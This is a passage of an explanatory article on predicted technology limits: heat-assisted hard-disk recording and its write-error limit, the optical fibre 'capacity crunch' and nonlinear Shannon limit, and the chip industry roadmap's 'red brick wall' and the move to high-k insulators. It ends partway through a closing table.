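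Seagate's slides show why this may take time. At 3 terabits per square inch, a bit measures about 21 by 10 nanometres and the read head is 13.5 nanometres wide, which is difficult to print. Very small grains also lose some of their magnetisation. Their Curie temperatures vary more, so some grains are too cold to write while others are already too hot. Seagate lists several ideas for going further, including arranging the grains more regularly and storing three or more states in one place instead of two.

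Western Digital instead backed microwaves, which also make grains easier to flip. It planned to introduce the technology in 2019, but Lantz found no product by 2024. He also records the company's earlier view that HAMR would probably never compete on cost. Western Digital now says that HAMR is worth its extra cost and risk at 40 TB and above, and it has kept improving conventional drives in the meantime. Its 40 TB shingled drive uses no heat, and Western Digital (2026) says it can extend that line to 60 TB by borrowing from HAMR, though Blocks & Files noted that the company gave no details.

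*西部数据电话会* (鲍) reports that Western Digital expects to finish testing HAMR drives with two cloud customers in early 2027 and to begin volume shipments by mid-2027. TechRadar's *Now that's a mega drive* (2026) gives 2029 as the date for Western Digital's first 100 TB drives. These are company plans, and the industry missed every date in the table above. Lantz's 2024 estimate of 50 TB by 2028 currently matches Seagate's schedule.

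### The limit on writing with heat

Most estimates of the highest possible density were based on how small a grain can be and still keep its magnetic direction. Richter and colleagues examined whether the head could reliably set that direction. Their lead author worked at Hitachi's disk business, which had good reason to want a high estimate.

The head's field makes one direction lower in energy than the other. Heat still leaves some grains pointing the wrong way, even when the field is strong enough to flip all of them. If the grains have time to settle, the share of errors is

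error rate = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(2E/kT))

where E is the energy of the grain's magnetisation in the field and kT is the thermal energy. In a conventional drive with a stability ratio of 60, E/kT is 120, and errors of this kind essentially never happen.

Heating the grains raises the error rate. Suppose the iron-platinum needs seven times the field the head can supply. To use the material's full advantage, the designer makes the grains a seventh as large, which divides E by seven. Close to the Curie temperature, the magnetisation is only a seventh of normal, which divides E by seven again. The grain is also about 2.5 times hotter in kelvin. Together these changes reduce E/kT from 120 to about 1, and the formula gives an error rate of about 12%.

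Designers can reduce the error rate by making the grains larger again, but that lowers density. In one of the paper's examples, an error rate of 1% needs grains with a stability ratio of 171, almost three times what storage requires, so density is limited by writing rather than storage.

The paper estimates a maximum of about 20 terabits per square inch and calls that figure optimistic. It assumes one grain per bit, magnetic material covering half the disk, a 1% error rate that codes can correct, a head field of 2 tesla and an improved iron-platinum alloy. It also assumes that grains settle completely during writing, which is the best case because a drive cannot control which way a grain pointed beforehand.

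The formula follows from thermodynamics, but the 20-terabit limit also depends on the listed assumptions. Seagate hopes to store more than two states in one place, which would change one of those assumptions. Drives would take about twelve years to reach the limit from roughly 2 terabits at 20% growth a year, the rate Western Digital quotes from an industry projection for HAMR. Conventional films with many grains per bit would have problems earlier.

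### Did this wall fall?

Disk makers got past the limit on perpendicular recording, but density then grew more slowly than before. Growth nearly stopped close to the 1 terabit per square inch that simulations in 2002 had approached for perpendicular disks. Even that limit was somewhat flexible, since Western Digital's 40 TB drive stores about 3.6 TB on each of its eleven disks without heat, only a fifth less than Seagate's heat-assisted (HAMR) disks.

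The delay was expensive for users. Lantz shows the price per gigabyte flattening along with density, and expects more archives to move to tape as a result. The delay was partly a business decision, since Western Digital chose to wait until HAMR made financial sense. But Seagate had wanted to sell HAMR since 2008 and spent more than a decade making it reliable, which suggests that engineering was the main cause.

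The 39% pace could not have lasted much longer in any case. If product density had kept growing that fast after 2009, it would have reached Richter and colleagues' 20 terabits in about 2020.

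## Did optical fibre run out of capacity?

Like hard disks, optical fibre improved by about 60% a year for a long time and then slowed sharply. In 2009 researchers began to warn of a "capacity crunch", in which demand for data would outgrow what a fibre can carry. They were largely right about the limit of a single standard fibre over long distances, but the shortage they expected has not arrived, mainly because network operators could use more fibres.

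### How one fibre carries many colours

A standard fibre is a glass thread an eighth of a millimetre thick. Light travels along its central core, which is so narrow that the light can follow only one path. A transmitter sends data by changing the light's strength and phase many billions of times a second, and each change is called a symbol. A symbol chosen from 4 possible states carries 2 bits, and one chosen from 256 carries 8. Light can also vibrate in two perpendicular directions, called polarisations, and each can carry its own data.

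A single laser uses only a sliver of the range of colours that glass lets through. Operators therefore send many colours of infrared light through the same fibre, which engineers call wavelength-division multiplexing:

1. Dozens of lasers each produce light of a slightly different wavelength, and each beam gets its own stream of data.
2. A device merges the beams into one fibre.
3. The glass absorbs and scatters light, so only about 2.5% remains after 80 kilometres. At roughly that spacing, amplifiers boost all the colours at once.
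4. At the far end, another device separates the colours and sends each to its own receiver.

Bandwidth is the width of the range of colours a system uses, measured in terahertz (THz, trillions of cycles per second). Most systems use the C band, which covers wavelengths of 1,530 to 1,565 nanometres and is about 5 THz wide.

### Why extra power buys little

In 1948 Claude Shannon, the American mathematician who founded information theory, proved that a noisy channel has a maximum rate at which it can carry data almost without error:

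capacity = bandwidth × log2(1 + signal ÷ noise)

Signal and noise are both measured as power here. A good enough error-correcting code can remove practically all mistakes, but only at rates below the maximum. In a long fibre, the noise comes mainly from the amplifiers, which add some random light.

If the signal is 31 times as strong as the noise, each hertz of bandwidth can carry 5 bits per second in each polarisation, because log2(1 + 31) is 5. Doubling the power raises the ratio to 62 and the capacity to just under 6 bits, a gain of 20%. To double the capacity from 5 bits to 10, the ratio has to reach 1,023, which takes 33 times the power. But if the original power is split between two fibres, each has a ratio of 15.5 and carries about 4 bits, so together they carry 62% more than one fibre did.

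Lavery, Maher and colleagues (2015), in *Why compensating fibre nonlinearity will never meet capacity demands*, considered the extreme case of a fibre so short that light passes through it unchanged, leaving only the noise that comes from light arriving as photons. In 15 THz of bandwidth, 100 terabits (trillions of bits) per second needs less than a milliwatt of light. Ten times as much, a petabit per second, needs about 100,000 watts, and a few tens of watts destroys a typical fibre. Over the full 50 THz or so that such a fibre can use, a petabit per second needs only about 10 milliwatts, but 10 petabits per second needs 1.8 × 10²⁵ watts, roughly a twentieth of the Sun's output.

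They therefore put the practical upper limit for one single-core fibre at about 1 petabit (1,000 terabits) per second. By their formula, even 30 watts of light would raise this to only about 2 petabits per second. This is close to a hard limit, because its only design assumptions are the 50 THz bandwidth and the strength of the glass.

### Why too much light reduces capacity

Long fibres distort signals at much lower power because of the Kerr effect, in which strong light slightly raises the refractive index of glass and so slows down. The brighter the light at any moment, the more its phase shifts. A signal therefore distorts both itself and the signals at neighbouring colours. A receiver tuned to one colour does not pick up the data carried by the others, so the disturbance they cause looks like random noise.

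This distortion grows as the cube of the power. In a simple model,

signal ÷ noise = P ÷ (N + ηP³)

where P is the signal power, N is the noise from the amplifiers and η measures how much distortion the Kerr effect causes on that link. At high power, doubling P doubles the signal but multiplies the distortion by eight. The ratio peaks when the distortion equals half the amplifier noise. The table shows what happens on a link whose best ratio is 31, in bits per second per hertz for each polarisation.

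| Power, relative to the best | Without the Kerr effect | With the Kerr effect |
|---|---|---|
| ¼ | 3.7 | 3.6 |
| ½ | 4.6 | 4.5 |
| 1 | 5.6 | 5.0 |
| 2 | 6.6 | 4.3 |
| 4 | 7.5 | 2.7 |

Engineers call this peak the nonlinear Shannon limit. Andrew Ellis, in *Current Capacity Limits and Activities within the EU Project MODE-GAP*, put it at about 5 bits per second per hertz in each polarisation for a link of 2,000 kilometres. With two polarisations and 5 THz of bandwidth in the C band, that gives about 50 terabits per second.

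Better glass raises the limit only slightly. The distortion η grows with the square of the fibre's nonlinear coefficient, which measures how strongly the fibre responds to bright light, and the best ratio varies with the inverse cube root of η. Halving the coefficient therefore raises the best ratio by 59%, which adds about two-thirds of a bit on the link in the table.

### The forecasts of a crunch

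In 2001 the physicists Mitra and Stark calculated that a fibre's capacity reaches a maximum as power increases. Andrew Chraplyvy of Bell Labs gave the problem its popular name in 2009 with *Plenary paper: The coming capacity crunch*. Capacity per fibre had risen a hundredfold every ten years, to several terabits per second in commercial systems and 32 in the laboratory. Chraplyvy warned that operators and equipment makers had treated this capacity as practically limitless, but engineers were now struggling to squeeze out "the last few doublings".

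Demand was growing by about 40% a year, and in 2012 Ellis used this rate to predict when capacity would run short. He forecast that an operator who needed to add several 100-gigabit channels to a route that year would need to add entire fibres' worth of capacity at a time ten years later. Demand would grow 29-fold over that decade, so the forecast implies an increase from about 1.7 to 50 terabits per second. Ellis expected that operators would have to lay new cables on a large scale soon afterwards.

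Peter Winzer and Roland Ryf, also of Bell Labs, made a similar calculation a few years later. According to Gazettabyte's *How scaling optical networks is soon to change*, which includes an interview with Winzer, they started from systems of 10 terabits per second in 2010 and assumed growth of 30 to 40% a year. They projected that a route would need 200 terabits per second by 2021 and estimated that one fibre could carry at most 75.

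The Royal Society in London held a meeting on the subject in 2015. In their summary, *Communication networks beyond the capacity crunch*, Ellis, Mac Suibhne and colleagues (2016) called the existence of a crunch "certain" but its timing a matter for speculation. They meant that networks would keep working with a restricted supply of new capacity, whereas an oil crunch can mean that the oil is running out. Copper cables had faced a similar crunch at around 1 gigabit per second, and optical fibre had replaced them. This time, they reported, most people in the industry expected the answer to be parallel paths, at first just more fibres side by side.

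### Is the limit fundamental?

Some researchers objected to the idea of a nonlinear Shannon limit. Polina Bayvel of University College London told *Fibre Systems*, in "Harnessing the nonlinear communication regime", that the argument had come close to a stand-up row. She calls the term a misnomer because Shannon's formula assumes noise that is independent of the signal. Distortion from the Kerr effect depends on the signal and follows a known equation, so someone who knows the signal and the fibre can calculate the distortion and undo it. Marco Secondini, a researcher in Pisa, said that treating the distortion as noise gives a rate that engineers can achieve, but does not prove that they can't do better. He said the ultimate capacity is unknown.

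Engineers have two main ways of cancelling the distortion. A chip in the receiver can run the equation backwards, which simulates sending the signal back down the fibre to its starting point. Or an optical device halfway along the link can turn the signal into a kind of mirror image, so that the second half of the journey undoes the distortion from the first. Both methods leave some distortion, because the signal also interacts with random light from the amplifiers, which no receiver can calculate in advance.

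Ellis accepted much of the criticism. In the review *Performance limits in optical communications due to fiber nonlinearity*, Ellis, McCarthy and colleagues (2015) agreed that compensation can readily overcome the original limit. A new limit then applies, caused by the mixing of signal and noise, and Shannon's formula with amplifier noise alone remains an upper bound. So the nonlinear Shannon limit is conditional, and a hard limit for any given power lies somewhat above it.

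The same paper estimated what cancellation would be worth to a whole country's network, by counting how many parallel fibres an operator would need for some very large future demand. With demand growing at 40% a year, each saving in fibres translates into a delay:

| Method | Fibres needed, compared with no cancellation | Time gained |
|---|---|---|
| Calculation in the receiver | 86% at best | 5 months |
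| One optical device on each link | 50% | 2 years |
| Optical devices at every amplifier | as low as 25% | 4 years |

The two lower rows apply only to suitable networks, such as those of large countries, and the model was rough. Lavery and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from the physics. An experiment in 2012 sent 102 terabits per second over 240 kilometres, and they calculated that even a perfect system with the same power and bandwidth would carry less than three times as much. Bayvel, a leading critic of the limit, co-wrote the paper and so agreed that exceeding the limit would not let capacity keep up with demand.

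There were also practical objections. Gabriel Charlet of Nokia told Fibre Systems that operators would not accept new devices along their lines without very significant gains, and that the processing in the receiver might be too complex. Alex Alvarado, a researcher in Eindhoven who hopes to double existing rates by designing signals from the start for a fibre that distorts them, pointed out that the chips would use far more power than was in the extra light they allowed into the fibre.

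### Better receivers and more colours

The last large improvement within the C band came from coherent receivers. Older receivers measured only the brightness of the light, but coherent ones also measure its phase, so the transmitter can use many more states to encode data. Manufacturers began selling them for long-distance links around 2010, together with codes that work close to Shannon's maximum. Ellis estimated in 2012 that coherent detection had increased capacity less than tenfold. In his chart of laboratory records, total capacity had resumed its earlier growth after the dot-com crash, but capacity multiplied by distance had not.

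Since then, faster electronics have mostly let each colour carry more data without adding much to the fibre's total capacity. Gazettabyte gives the example of a 400-gigabit channel that takes up 75 gigahertz and an 800-gigabit channel that takes up 150, so both carry 5.3 bits per second per hertz. Brian Smith of Lumentum, a maker of optical components, said in 2024 that the C band had largely reached its capacity and that operators were adding the neighbouring L band, which doubles the spectrum from 5 to 10 terahertz.

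Laboratories have gone much further by using nearly the whole range of colours that glass carries well, with new amplifiers for each part of it. University College London set a record of 178 terabits per second in 2020 using 16.8 THz of bandwidth, according to IEEE Spectrum's *100 Million Zoom Sessions Over a Single Optical Fiber*. Japan's National Institute of Information and Communications Technology (NICT) reached 402 terabits per second in 2024 using 37.5 THz. NICT's *World Record* (2026) reports the latest figure, 450 terabits per second over 39 kilometres of fibre already installed under London, with 1,273 colours spread over 42.4 THz. All three records work out at 10.6 to 10.7 bits per second per hertz, so practically all of the gain since 2020 came from using more bandwidth. The 450 figure is an estimate of what the received signal could carry with an ideal error-correcting code.

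Data rates are lower over long distances. In March 2026 the Japanese company NTT became the first to pass 100 terabits per second over 2,000 kilometres, as GlobeNewswire's *Researchers send 100 Tb/s of data over 2,000 km* (2026) reported. That is twice Ellis's figure for the same distance, but NTT used the C, L and S bands together. Its 92 channels must have filled at least about 18 THz, so it sent no more than about 5.5 bits per second per hertz. Ellis's limit allows 10 for both polarisations.

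Published capacity limits for a single ordinary fibre have risen as assumptions about bandwidth and distance have changed, much as the predicted limits of optical lithography kept moving.

| Limit (terabits per second) | Who gave it | Assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | Ellis, 2012 | C band, 2,000 km |
| 75 | Winzer and Ryf | One commercial system |
| 100 | Yan Chao, CICT, 2026 | C and L bands |
| 250 | NICT, 2025 | One core, one path for the light |
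| 1,000 | Lavery and colleagues, 2015 | All usable colours, photon noise only |

NICT's own laboratory had sent 402 terabits per second through a standard fibre a year before NICT published the figure of 250, so that figure presumably applies to longer distances.

### More fibres and more cores

The simplest solution to a full fibre is to use the one next to it. Winzer said that established telephone companies had plenty of spare fibre and traffic growth of only 20 to 30% a year, so he was confident that the limit was not a problem for them. He expected the large internet companies to need parallel paths by 2018 to 2020. By his estimate, a data centre with 400,000 servers might send out a petabit per second, and a single fibre could not carry even a tenth of that.

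Parallel fibres also have an advantage under Shannon's formula, because spreading power over several fibres gives more capacity than concentrating it in one. Jörg-Peter Elbers of the equipment maker ADVA reported after a 2019 conference that interest in exotic fibres had weakened, and that adding ordinary fibres, each running at low power, looked like the energy-efficient choice. Smith also expected the next step after the L band to be adding fibre pairs, and saw the challenge as keeping costs from rising in proportion.

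Multi-core fibre puts several cores inside one thread of glass. NICT's *World Record Achieved in Transmission Capacity and Distance* (2025) describes a 19-core fibre, no thicker than a standard one, that carried 1.02 petabits per second over 1,808 kilometres. Light leaks between the closely packed cores, so a processor at the far end has to separate the 19 signals. Each core carried about 54 terabits per second, almost exactly Ellis's limit for one fibre over a similar distance, although NICT used the L band as well. Later that year NICT (2025) got three parallel paths instead of one from a fibre that already meets the standards, by sending light of a shorter wavelength than the fibre was designed for.

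In October 2026 the Chinese state-owned group CICT announced a rate of 3.2 petabits per second over 10.3 kilometres of 24-core fibre. Mediasat's *Chinese engineers push fiber to 3.2 Pbps on commercial hardware* (2026) reports that hardware meeting commercial standards processed the signals in real time. Laboratories have reached 5.29 petabits per second on similar fibre, but Tom's Hardware's *3.2 Petabits per second real-time optical fiber transfer speed world record* notes that such results often depend on experimental equipment.

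Multi-core fibre is still at the trial stage in ordinary networks. IEEE ComSoc's *STL completes successful Multi-Core Fiber (MCF) trial with Colt in London, UK* describes tests of a four-core fibre on routes of about 9 and 63 kilometres, at a line rate of 800 gigabits per second, which standard fibre can also carry.

### Fibres filled with air

Hollow-core fibre reduces the Kerr effect itself by guiding light through air instead of glass. Ellis's 2012 comparison assumed a nonlinear coefficient a thousand times smaller than in ordinary fibre, which makes η a million times smaller in the simple model above. The best ratio of signal to noise rises a hundredfold, from 31 to 3,100, and capacity rises from 5 to 11.6 bits per second per hertz in each polarisation. Almost eliminating the Kerr effect therefore only a little more than doubles the capacity, and it takes a hundred times the power. Lower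 losses would increase capacity further, because the amplifiers would have less to make up and would add less noise.

Ellis assumed a loss of 0.05 decibels per kilometre, a quarter of that of ordinary fibre and far lower than anyone could achieve at the time. The Chinese manufacturer YOFC has since recorded 0.040 in the laboratory, and its commercial fibre is now consistently below 0.1, according to Franco in *A hollow-core fiber cable just carried 51.3 Tb/s across 200 km*. At 0.1, about 1% of the light survives 200 kilometres, compared with 0.01% in ordinary glass. YOFC and its partners sent 51.3 terabits per second over 206.5 kilometres of commercial cable without an amplifier along the way. Gases in the air inside the fibre absorb certain colours, so the engineers had to set the power and data rate of each channel separately.

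Customers seem to want hollow-core fibre mainly for speed. Light travels about one and a half times as fast through the air in its core as through glass, which helps stock traders and lets companies place linked data centres further apart. Ellis and colleagues predicted in 2016 that finance would be one of the first uses. Microsoft bought a hollow-core company in 2022, and Amazon's cloud business says it wants more of the fibre than suppliers can provide.

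### The limit and the shortage

The forecast for a single fibre has held up well. Laboratory records rose from 32 terabits per second in 2009 to 450 in 2026, an average of 17% a year. A hundredfold rise per decade would require 58% a year. Engineers achieved this growth by using more colours of light, mostly over short distances. None of the long-distance results above beat Ellis's limit per hertz in a glass core.

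Ellis's date for the shortage was a few years early, mostly because the assumed growth rate was too high. Smith cites a common industry estimate that internet traffic grows 30% a year. AT&T reported slightly more than that for the three years to 2023, and the research firm TeleGeography found between 25 and 45% depending on the region. At 30%, traffic takes nearly 13 years to grow 29-fold instead of ten, which moves the forecast from 2022 to about 2025. In 2024 Smith expected the C and L bands of a single fibre to fill up in two to three years.

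The shortage has not happened. In 2024, fifteen years after Chraplyvy's warning, a workshop at the industry's main American conference was still discussing whether a crunch was looming. TeleGeography puts the world's total international bandwidth at 2,259 terabits per second in 2026, which 46 standard fibres could carry even at Ellis's figure of 50 terabits per second each. A network needs far more fibres than that because its traffic is spread over many routes, but each route can have several fibres, and operators can pay to add more.

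Chraplyvy ended his abstract with the question "But what then?", and the forecasters who followed him mostly gave the right answer. They predicted both the limit and the way round it, unlike the lithographers who expected X-rays to replace light. Ellis and colleagues defined "crunch" in 2016 as a restricted supply of new capacity. In that sense the crunch has partly happened, because the cheap doublings of capacity inside a single fibre are nearly over and operators increasingly have to pay for each new path.

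## What was the chip roadmap's "red brick wall", and did coordination bring it down?

From 1992, engineers from rival chip companies jointly forecast what each future generation of chips would need, and marked in red every requirement that nobody yet knew how to meet in a factory. Around 2000, red cells ran right across the tables for dates only a few years away, and engineers called this the "red brick wall". Chipmakers got past it, mainly by changing what transistors are made of, but it is much harder to establish whether the joint planning was the reason they succeeded.

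### How the roadmaps worked

The first roadmap was American and was prompted by fear of Japanese competition. Kyu's *Semiconductor Technology Roadmaps*, a study of the published editions written in about 2018, begins its history in 1982, when the Semiconductor Industry Association, the trade body of US chipmakers, set up the Semiconductor Research Corporation to fund university research. Japan overtook the United States in market share a few years later. In 1987 American chipmakers and the US government responded with SEMATECH, a consortium that helped suppliers improve their manufacturing equipment.

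SEMATECH held planning workshops from the start, and in November 1992 the industry's trade association gathered about 200 people in Texas for a more ambitious one. Spencer and Seidel, who both worked at SEMATECH, describe the process in *International Technology Roadmaps* (2004). Gordon Moore chaired the workshop, which set out the industry's needs for five generations of chips, up to 2007. New editions followed in 1994 and 1997 under the name National Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors. In 1998 the association invited Europe, Japan, Korea and Taiwan to join, and the document became the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors (ITRS). For the 2001 edition, 839 experts volunteered their time.

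They filled in the tables from the top down:

1. A coordinating committee assumed that past trends would continue, and set values for the half-pitch, the length of a transistor's gate and other headline figures over the next 15 years.
2. Working groups for lithography, wiring, transistors and so on calculated what those values demanded in their own field, such as the thickness of a particular layer.
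3. Each group then coloured its cells. White meant that chipmakers had a manufacturable solution and were improving it, yellow that they knew of one, and red that nobody did.

According to the *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors 2001 Edition* (2001), its headline targets rested partly on the commercial case for keeping up the old pace, and they balanced the working groups' tendency to be conservative. Many experts had doubted in 1994 that the pace could last, but Spencer and Seidel report that the planners kept the old rate because nobody could agree on how much slower to go.

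A red cell therefore marks a gap between an extrapolated trend and the engineering of the day. It does not mean that physics forbids the value. The committee distinguished two kinds of red. In one, the experts thought the industry would reach the value eventually, perhaps late, but had little confidence in any proposed solution. In the other, they thought the industry would never reach it, either because a workaround would make it irrelevant or because progress would end. Both kinds had the same colour, so readers of the tables could not tell a hard research problem from an expected end to progress. The ITRS's *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors 2003 Edition* (2003) added a category for cases where a temporary workaround would let production start on time.

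### A wall at 100 nanometres

In the 1999 edition, the planners warned that a "100 nm wall" could block further shrinking by 2005. Two years later they moved the date up to 2003, because the industry was shrinking its chips faster than planned and would reach the same physical problems sooner. In 1992 and 1994, the planners had not expected 100-nanometre features until 2007.

The red cells covered many subjects, and the committee noted that most now began within five years. "Traditional scaling", in which engineers made every part of a transistor smaller but kept the same materials, was running into the limits of those materials. The planners already had in mind "equivalent scaling", which would use new materials to achieve the electrical gains that smaller dimensions no longer could. They expected this to extend the life of the ordinary flat transistor by another five to ten years.

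Chipmaking continued to advance past the wall's predicted date. Intel started production of its 90-nanometre generation in 2003, followed by a 65-nanometre one. But new red cells had appeared for later generations. According to Kyu, every requirement for transistors beyond the 45-nanometre generation was red by 2005. As with the predicted limits of optical lithography, the predicted wall was repeatedly moved to later generations.

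### Why the gate's insulator stopped getting thinner

The best known red cell concerned a thin layer of silicon dioxide, the main ingredient of window glass, inside each transistor. A transistor has two terminals, the source and the drain, with a strip of silicon called the channel between them. A third terminal, the gate, sits above the channel. A voltage on the gate draws electrons into the channel, and current flows. The silicon dioxide separates the gate from the channel and keeps the gate's charge from leaking into it.

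The gate and the channel act as the two plates of a capacitor. For each unit of area,

capacitance = ε0 × k ÷ thickness

where ε0 is a constant of nature and k, the dielectric constant, measures how strongly the insulator responds to an electric field. A higher capacitance means that the same voltage draws more electrons into the channel. Engineers therefore thinned the insulator whenever they shortened the gate. Bohr, Chau and colleagues (2007), in *The High-k Solution*, four Intel engineers who worked on the problem, give its thickness as about 100 nanometres in the late 1960s and 1.2 nanometres in 2003. That is five atoms.

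At this thickness, electrons tunnel through the insulator. An electron behaves partly as a wave, which fades gradually inside an insulator. If the insulator is thin enough, some of the wave reaches the far side, and the electron has a chance of appearing there even though it lacks the energy to cross. That chance falls exponentially as the insulator gets thicker. In silicon dioxide, removing 0.2 nanometres raises the leakage roughly tenfold, and removing a whole layer of atoms raises it about twentyfold. Bohr and colleagues report that leakage first appeared in chips of the 2001 generation and was about 100 times worse two years later. The leakage made laptops run hot and drained their batteries.

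The acceptable amount of leakage depends on the product. *Future roadblocks and solutions in silicon technology* (Arden, 2003) reproduces the relevant rows of the 2001 roadmap. The first two columns of figures below apply to fast processors, and the third applies to chips for battery-powered devices that spend most of their time on standby. The last column shows what Intel made.

| Year | Required thickness, fast processors (nm) | Allowed leakage, fast processors (amps per cm²) | Allowed leakage, standby chips (amps per cm²) | Intel's processors (nm) |
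|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2003 | 1.1–1.5 | 156 | 0.0015 | 1.2 |
| 2005 | 0.8–1.3 | 938 | 0.0022 | 1.2 |
| 2007 | 0.6–1.1 | 4,000 | 0.0031 | 1.0 |

The planners allowed a fast processor in 2007 to leak over a million times as much as a standby chip. If gates covered 1% of a chip one centimetre square, a leakage of 4,000 amps per square centimetre of gate would total 40 amps, or about 40 watts at one volt. The planners expected low-power chips to reach the tunnelling limit first. Arden attributes the red cells for fast processors to a different cause, the difficulty of making such thin layers reliable and even.

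The tunnelling follows from quantum mechanics, and nobody has found a way to stop it in a layer that thin. But the limit on transistors held only if the insulator had to be silicon dioxide, as it had been since the 1960s.

### Equal control from a thicker layer

In the capacitance formula, a higher k makes up for a greater thickness. Engineers compare insulators by their equivalent thickness, the thickness of silicon dioxide that would give the same capacitance:

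equivalent thickness = actual thickness × 3.9 ÷ k

The 3.9 is the dielectric constant of silicon dioxide, according to Intel's *High-k and Metal Gate Transistor Research*. Physics Today's *Semiconductor industry switches to hafnium based transistors* reports that the new insulator was probably derived from hafnium oxide, with a constant six to eight times higher. With a constant six times that of silicon dioxide, a 6-nanometre layer controls the channel as well as 1 nanometre of silicon dioxide, and electrons must tunnel much further.

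In practice chipmakers usually leave a film of silicon dioxide, about two atoms thick, next to the silicon. If that film takes up 0.5 nanometres of a 1.0-nanometre equivalent thickness, the hafnium layer can use the other 0.5, which allows it to be 3 nanometres thick. The whole stack is then physically 3.5 nanometres thick. Semiconductor Digest reported the same equivalent thickness, 1.0 nanometres, for Intel's finished process.

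By the rule for silicon dioxide, a stack about three times thicker should cut tunnelling almost to nothing. The actual gain was smaller because hafnium oxide has a lower energy barrier for electrons. *Intel's Breakthrough in High-K Gate Dielectric Drives Moore's Law* (2004) claimed a reduction of more than 100-fold, which roughly cancelled the increase from previous generations.

### From the first experiments to the 2007 chips

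Bohr and colleagues recall that Intel and the other big chipmakers started research programmes in the mid-1990s, when they saw that the insulating layer in their transistors would soon be too few atoms thick to make any thinner. Intel's team tried at least eight compounds of aluminium, titanium, tantalum, hafnium, zirconium and lanthanum. They built simple capacitors with each one, then charged and discharged them repeatedly to see whether the relation between voltage and charge stayed the same.

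For two years the insulator never worked reliably, because charge got stuck in tiny gaps at its surface and a transistor would have behaved differently each time it switched. The team traced the fault to the way they deposited the material. They switched to a newer technique, atomic layer deposition, in which a gas reacts with the surface until one layer of atoms covers it, and then the reaction stops. A second gas adds the next layer. The hafnium and zirconium compounds made this way were much more stable.

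The team then built transistors, but they needed too much voltage to turn on and switched slowly. The molecules that give a high-k material its large k also vibrate, and the vibrations deflect electrons in the channel below. Simulations suggested that a gate with more free electrons would screen out the vibrations. Gates at the time were made of polysilicon (silicon made up of many small crystals), and a metal has hundreds of times more free electrons. A metal gate would also fix the voltage problem.

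This meant replacing the gate as well as the insulator, and it required two different metals because chips contain two kinds of transistor that work in opposite ways. The engineers wrote in IEEE Spectrum (2007) that the search for these metals was "full of dead ends". Many metals could not withstand the heat of later manufacturing steps, so Intel added the metal after the hot steps, a riskier way to build a chip.

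The first complete transistors of the new design worked in mid-2003, and Intel (2003) announced in November that it had identified the materials, though it kept the metals secret. A memory chip with a billion of the new transistors worked in January 2006, and processors followed a year later. Commercial production began in the second half of 2007 with the 45-nanometre generation, the year and generation Intel had named in 2004.

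The roadmap's experts had been right about much of this. In 2001 they wrote that chipmakers would have to replace both silicon dioxide and the polysilicon gate, though they gave other reasons for changing the gate, mainly that polysilicon loses some of its electrons next to the insulator, which in effect makes the insulator thicker. Their timing was less accurate. They expected high-k insulators around 2005, driven by demand from low-power chips, but Intel introduced them in fast processors in 2007. The 2003 edition's projections assumed high-k at the 65-nanometre generation, but Intel made that generation with the old insulator at the old thickness.

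### Copper, strained silicon and fins

Wires had a version of the same problem. Signals travel more slowly along a chip's wires when the wires have more resistance or more capacitance between them. Copper conducts better than the aluminium that chipmakers had used for decades, and IBM sold the first chips with copper wiring in 1998. Around 2000, leading companies also began replacing the silicon dioxide between the wires with "low-k" materials to reduce capacitance. These materials caused more problems than copper. The 2001 tables showed them being introduced more slowly than the 1999 tables had, which Arden attributes to severe difficulties with the materials and with fitting them into the manufacturing process.

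Strained silicon helps explain why two generations could manage without a thinner insulator. If engineers slightly stretch the silicon crystal in the channel, electrons move through it more easily, and squeezing it helps the other kind of transistor. More current then flows with the same gate length and insulator. Intel used strained silicon from its 90-nanometre generation in 2003. In that year's roadmap, it was one of several "technology boosters". The planners calculated that transistors could keep getting 17% faster each year if the industry adopted all of them, perhaps more than one per generation.

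Fin-shaped transistors address a different weakness. When the source and drain are very close together, current can leak between them deep in the silicon, where a gate on top has little control. Engineers can instead make the channel a thin upright ridge, or fin, and wrap the gate over three sides of it. The 2001 planners thought chipmakers might need such a design by about 2007. Arden expected another five to ten years of engineering, and Intel's first chips with fins went on sale in 2012, near the end of that range.

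### What the planners coordinated

Nobody had the job of carrying out the roadmap, and Kyu stresses that it contained no research programmes, budgets or named organisations. It set out how far ahead different groups should look. The idea was that companies would pay for the next two generations themselves and share the research for the third and fourth. Universities, government laboratories and consortia would lead on the fifth, where most cells were red.

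Suppliers of equipment and materials probably gained most from the roadmap. A firm that develops a new deposition machine needs years of work and several customers. No single chipmaker can tell it when the whole industry will be ready to buy, but the roadmap gave a date. Suppliers made up 22% of the roadmap's experts in 2001, and chipmakers just over half.

SEMATECH's member companies also acted on the plans. The 1987–88 workshops concluded that chips with more than two levels of wiring would need a flat surface between levels, and Spencer and Seidel say this led the consortium to focus on polishing wafers. Polishing later let lithographers work with a much shallower depth of focus. In 1992 the planners found that too little money was going into chip design, testing and packaging, and SEMATECH's board started work on these in 1993. The roadmap cost about $1 million a year to produce, in an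 industry with sales of well over $100 billion.

In 1987 the planners' lithography group listed X-rays among the options for 0.35-micrometre features but overlooked the possibility that ordinary lamps might reach that size. The industry did not settle on lamps until 1994.

### Did the roadmap cause the success?

In 2001 the ITRS committee described its own work as "an especially successful worldwide cooperation" that had improved research decisions at every level. Kyu argues that companies would not have lent their best people to a pointless exercise, and notes that 73% of the contributors in 2005 came from industry. This shows that companies valued the roadmap, but not that it sped anything up. They may have sent people to find out what their rivals were thinking.

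There is no good way to tell how the industry would have done without the roadmap, because every large chipmaker could read it for free. Moore's law had already held for more than 25 years before the first edition. Market share isn't clear evidence of the roadmap's effect either. The United States had regained the largest share by the early 1990s, before a roadmap could have had much effect, and Japan's share kept falling for decades even though its experts took part.

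Other coordinated efforts allow a rough comparison. Disk drive makers also had a joint roadmap, but their products fell far behind it. Governments and companies coordinated heavily on X-ray lithography, which never reached volume production. So a shared plan is not enough by itself, though neither example shows whether it helps.

Competition is the main rival explanation. Intel's engineers describe working against a countdown set by Moore's law while "just about everybody else" struggled with the same problems. By 2003 university laboratories and other companies had also settled on hafnium, so the choice of material was becoming common knowledge, though the recipe that worked was private. Semiconductor Today reported Intel's announcement of January 2007 alongside a parallel one from IBM and its partners AMD, Sony and Toshiba. With rivals so close behind, Intel had strong reason to hurry regardless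 of the roadmap's tables.

Competition also fits the late 1990s better than planning does. Companies reached 100 nanometres about four years earlier than the 1994 roadmap had scheduled, so the roadmap was not setting the pace then. The published dates may have given each company a target to beat, in which case the two explanations overlap.

Then there are the solutions that came late.

| Requirement | Roadmap's date | What happened |
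|---|---|---|
| High-k insulator | Around 2005 (2001 edition) | 2007 |
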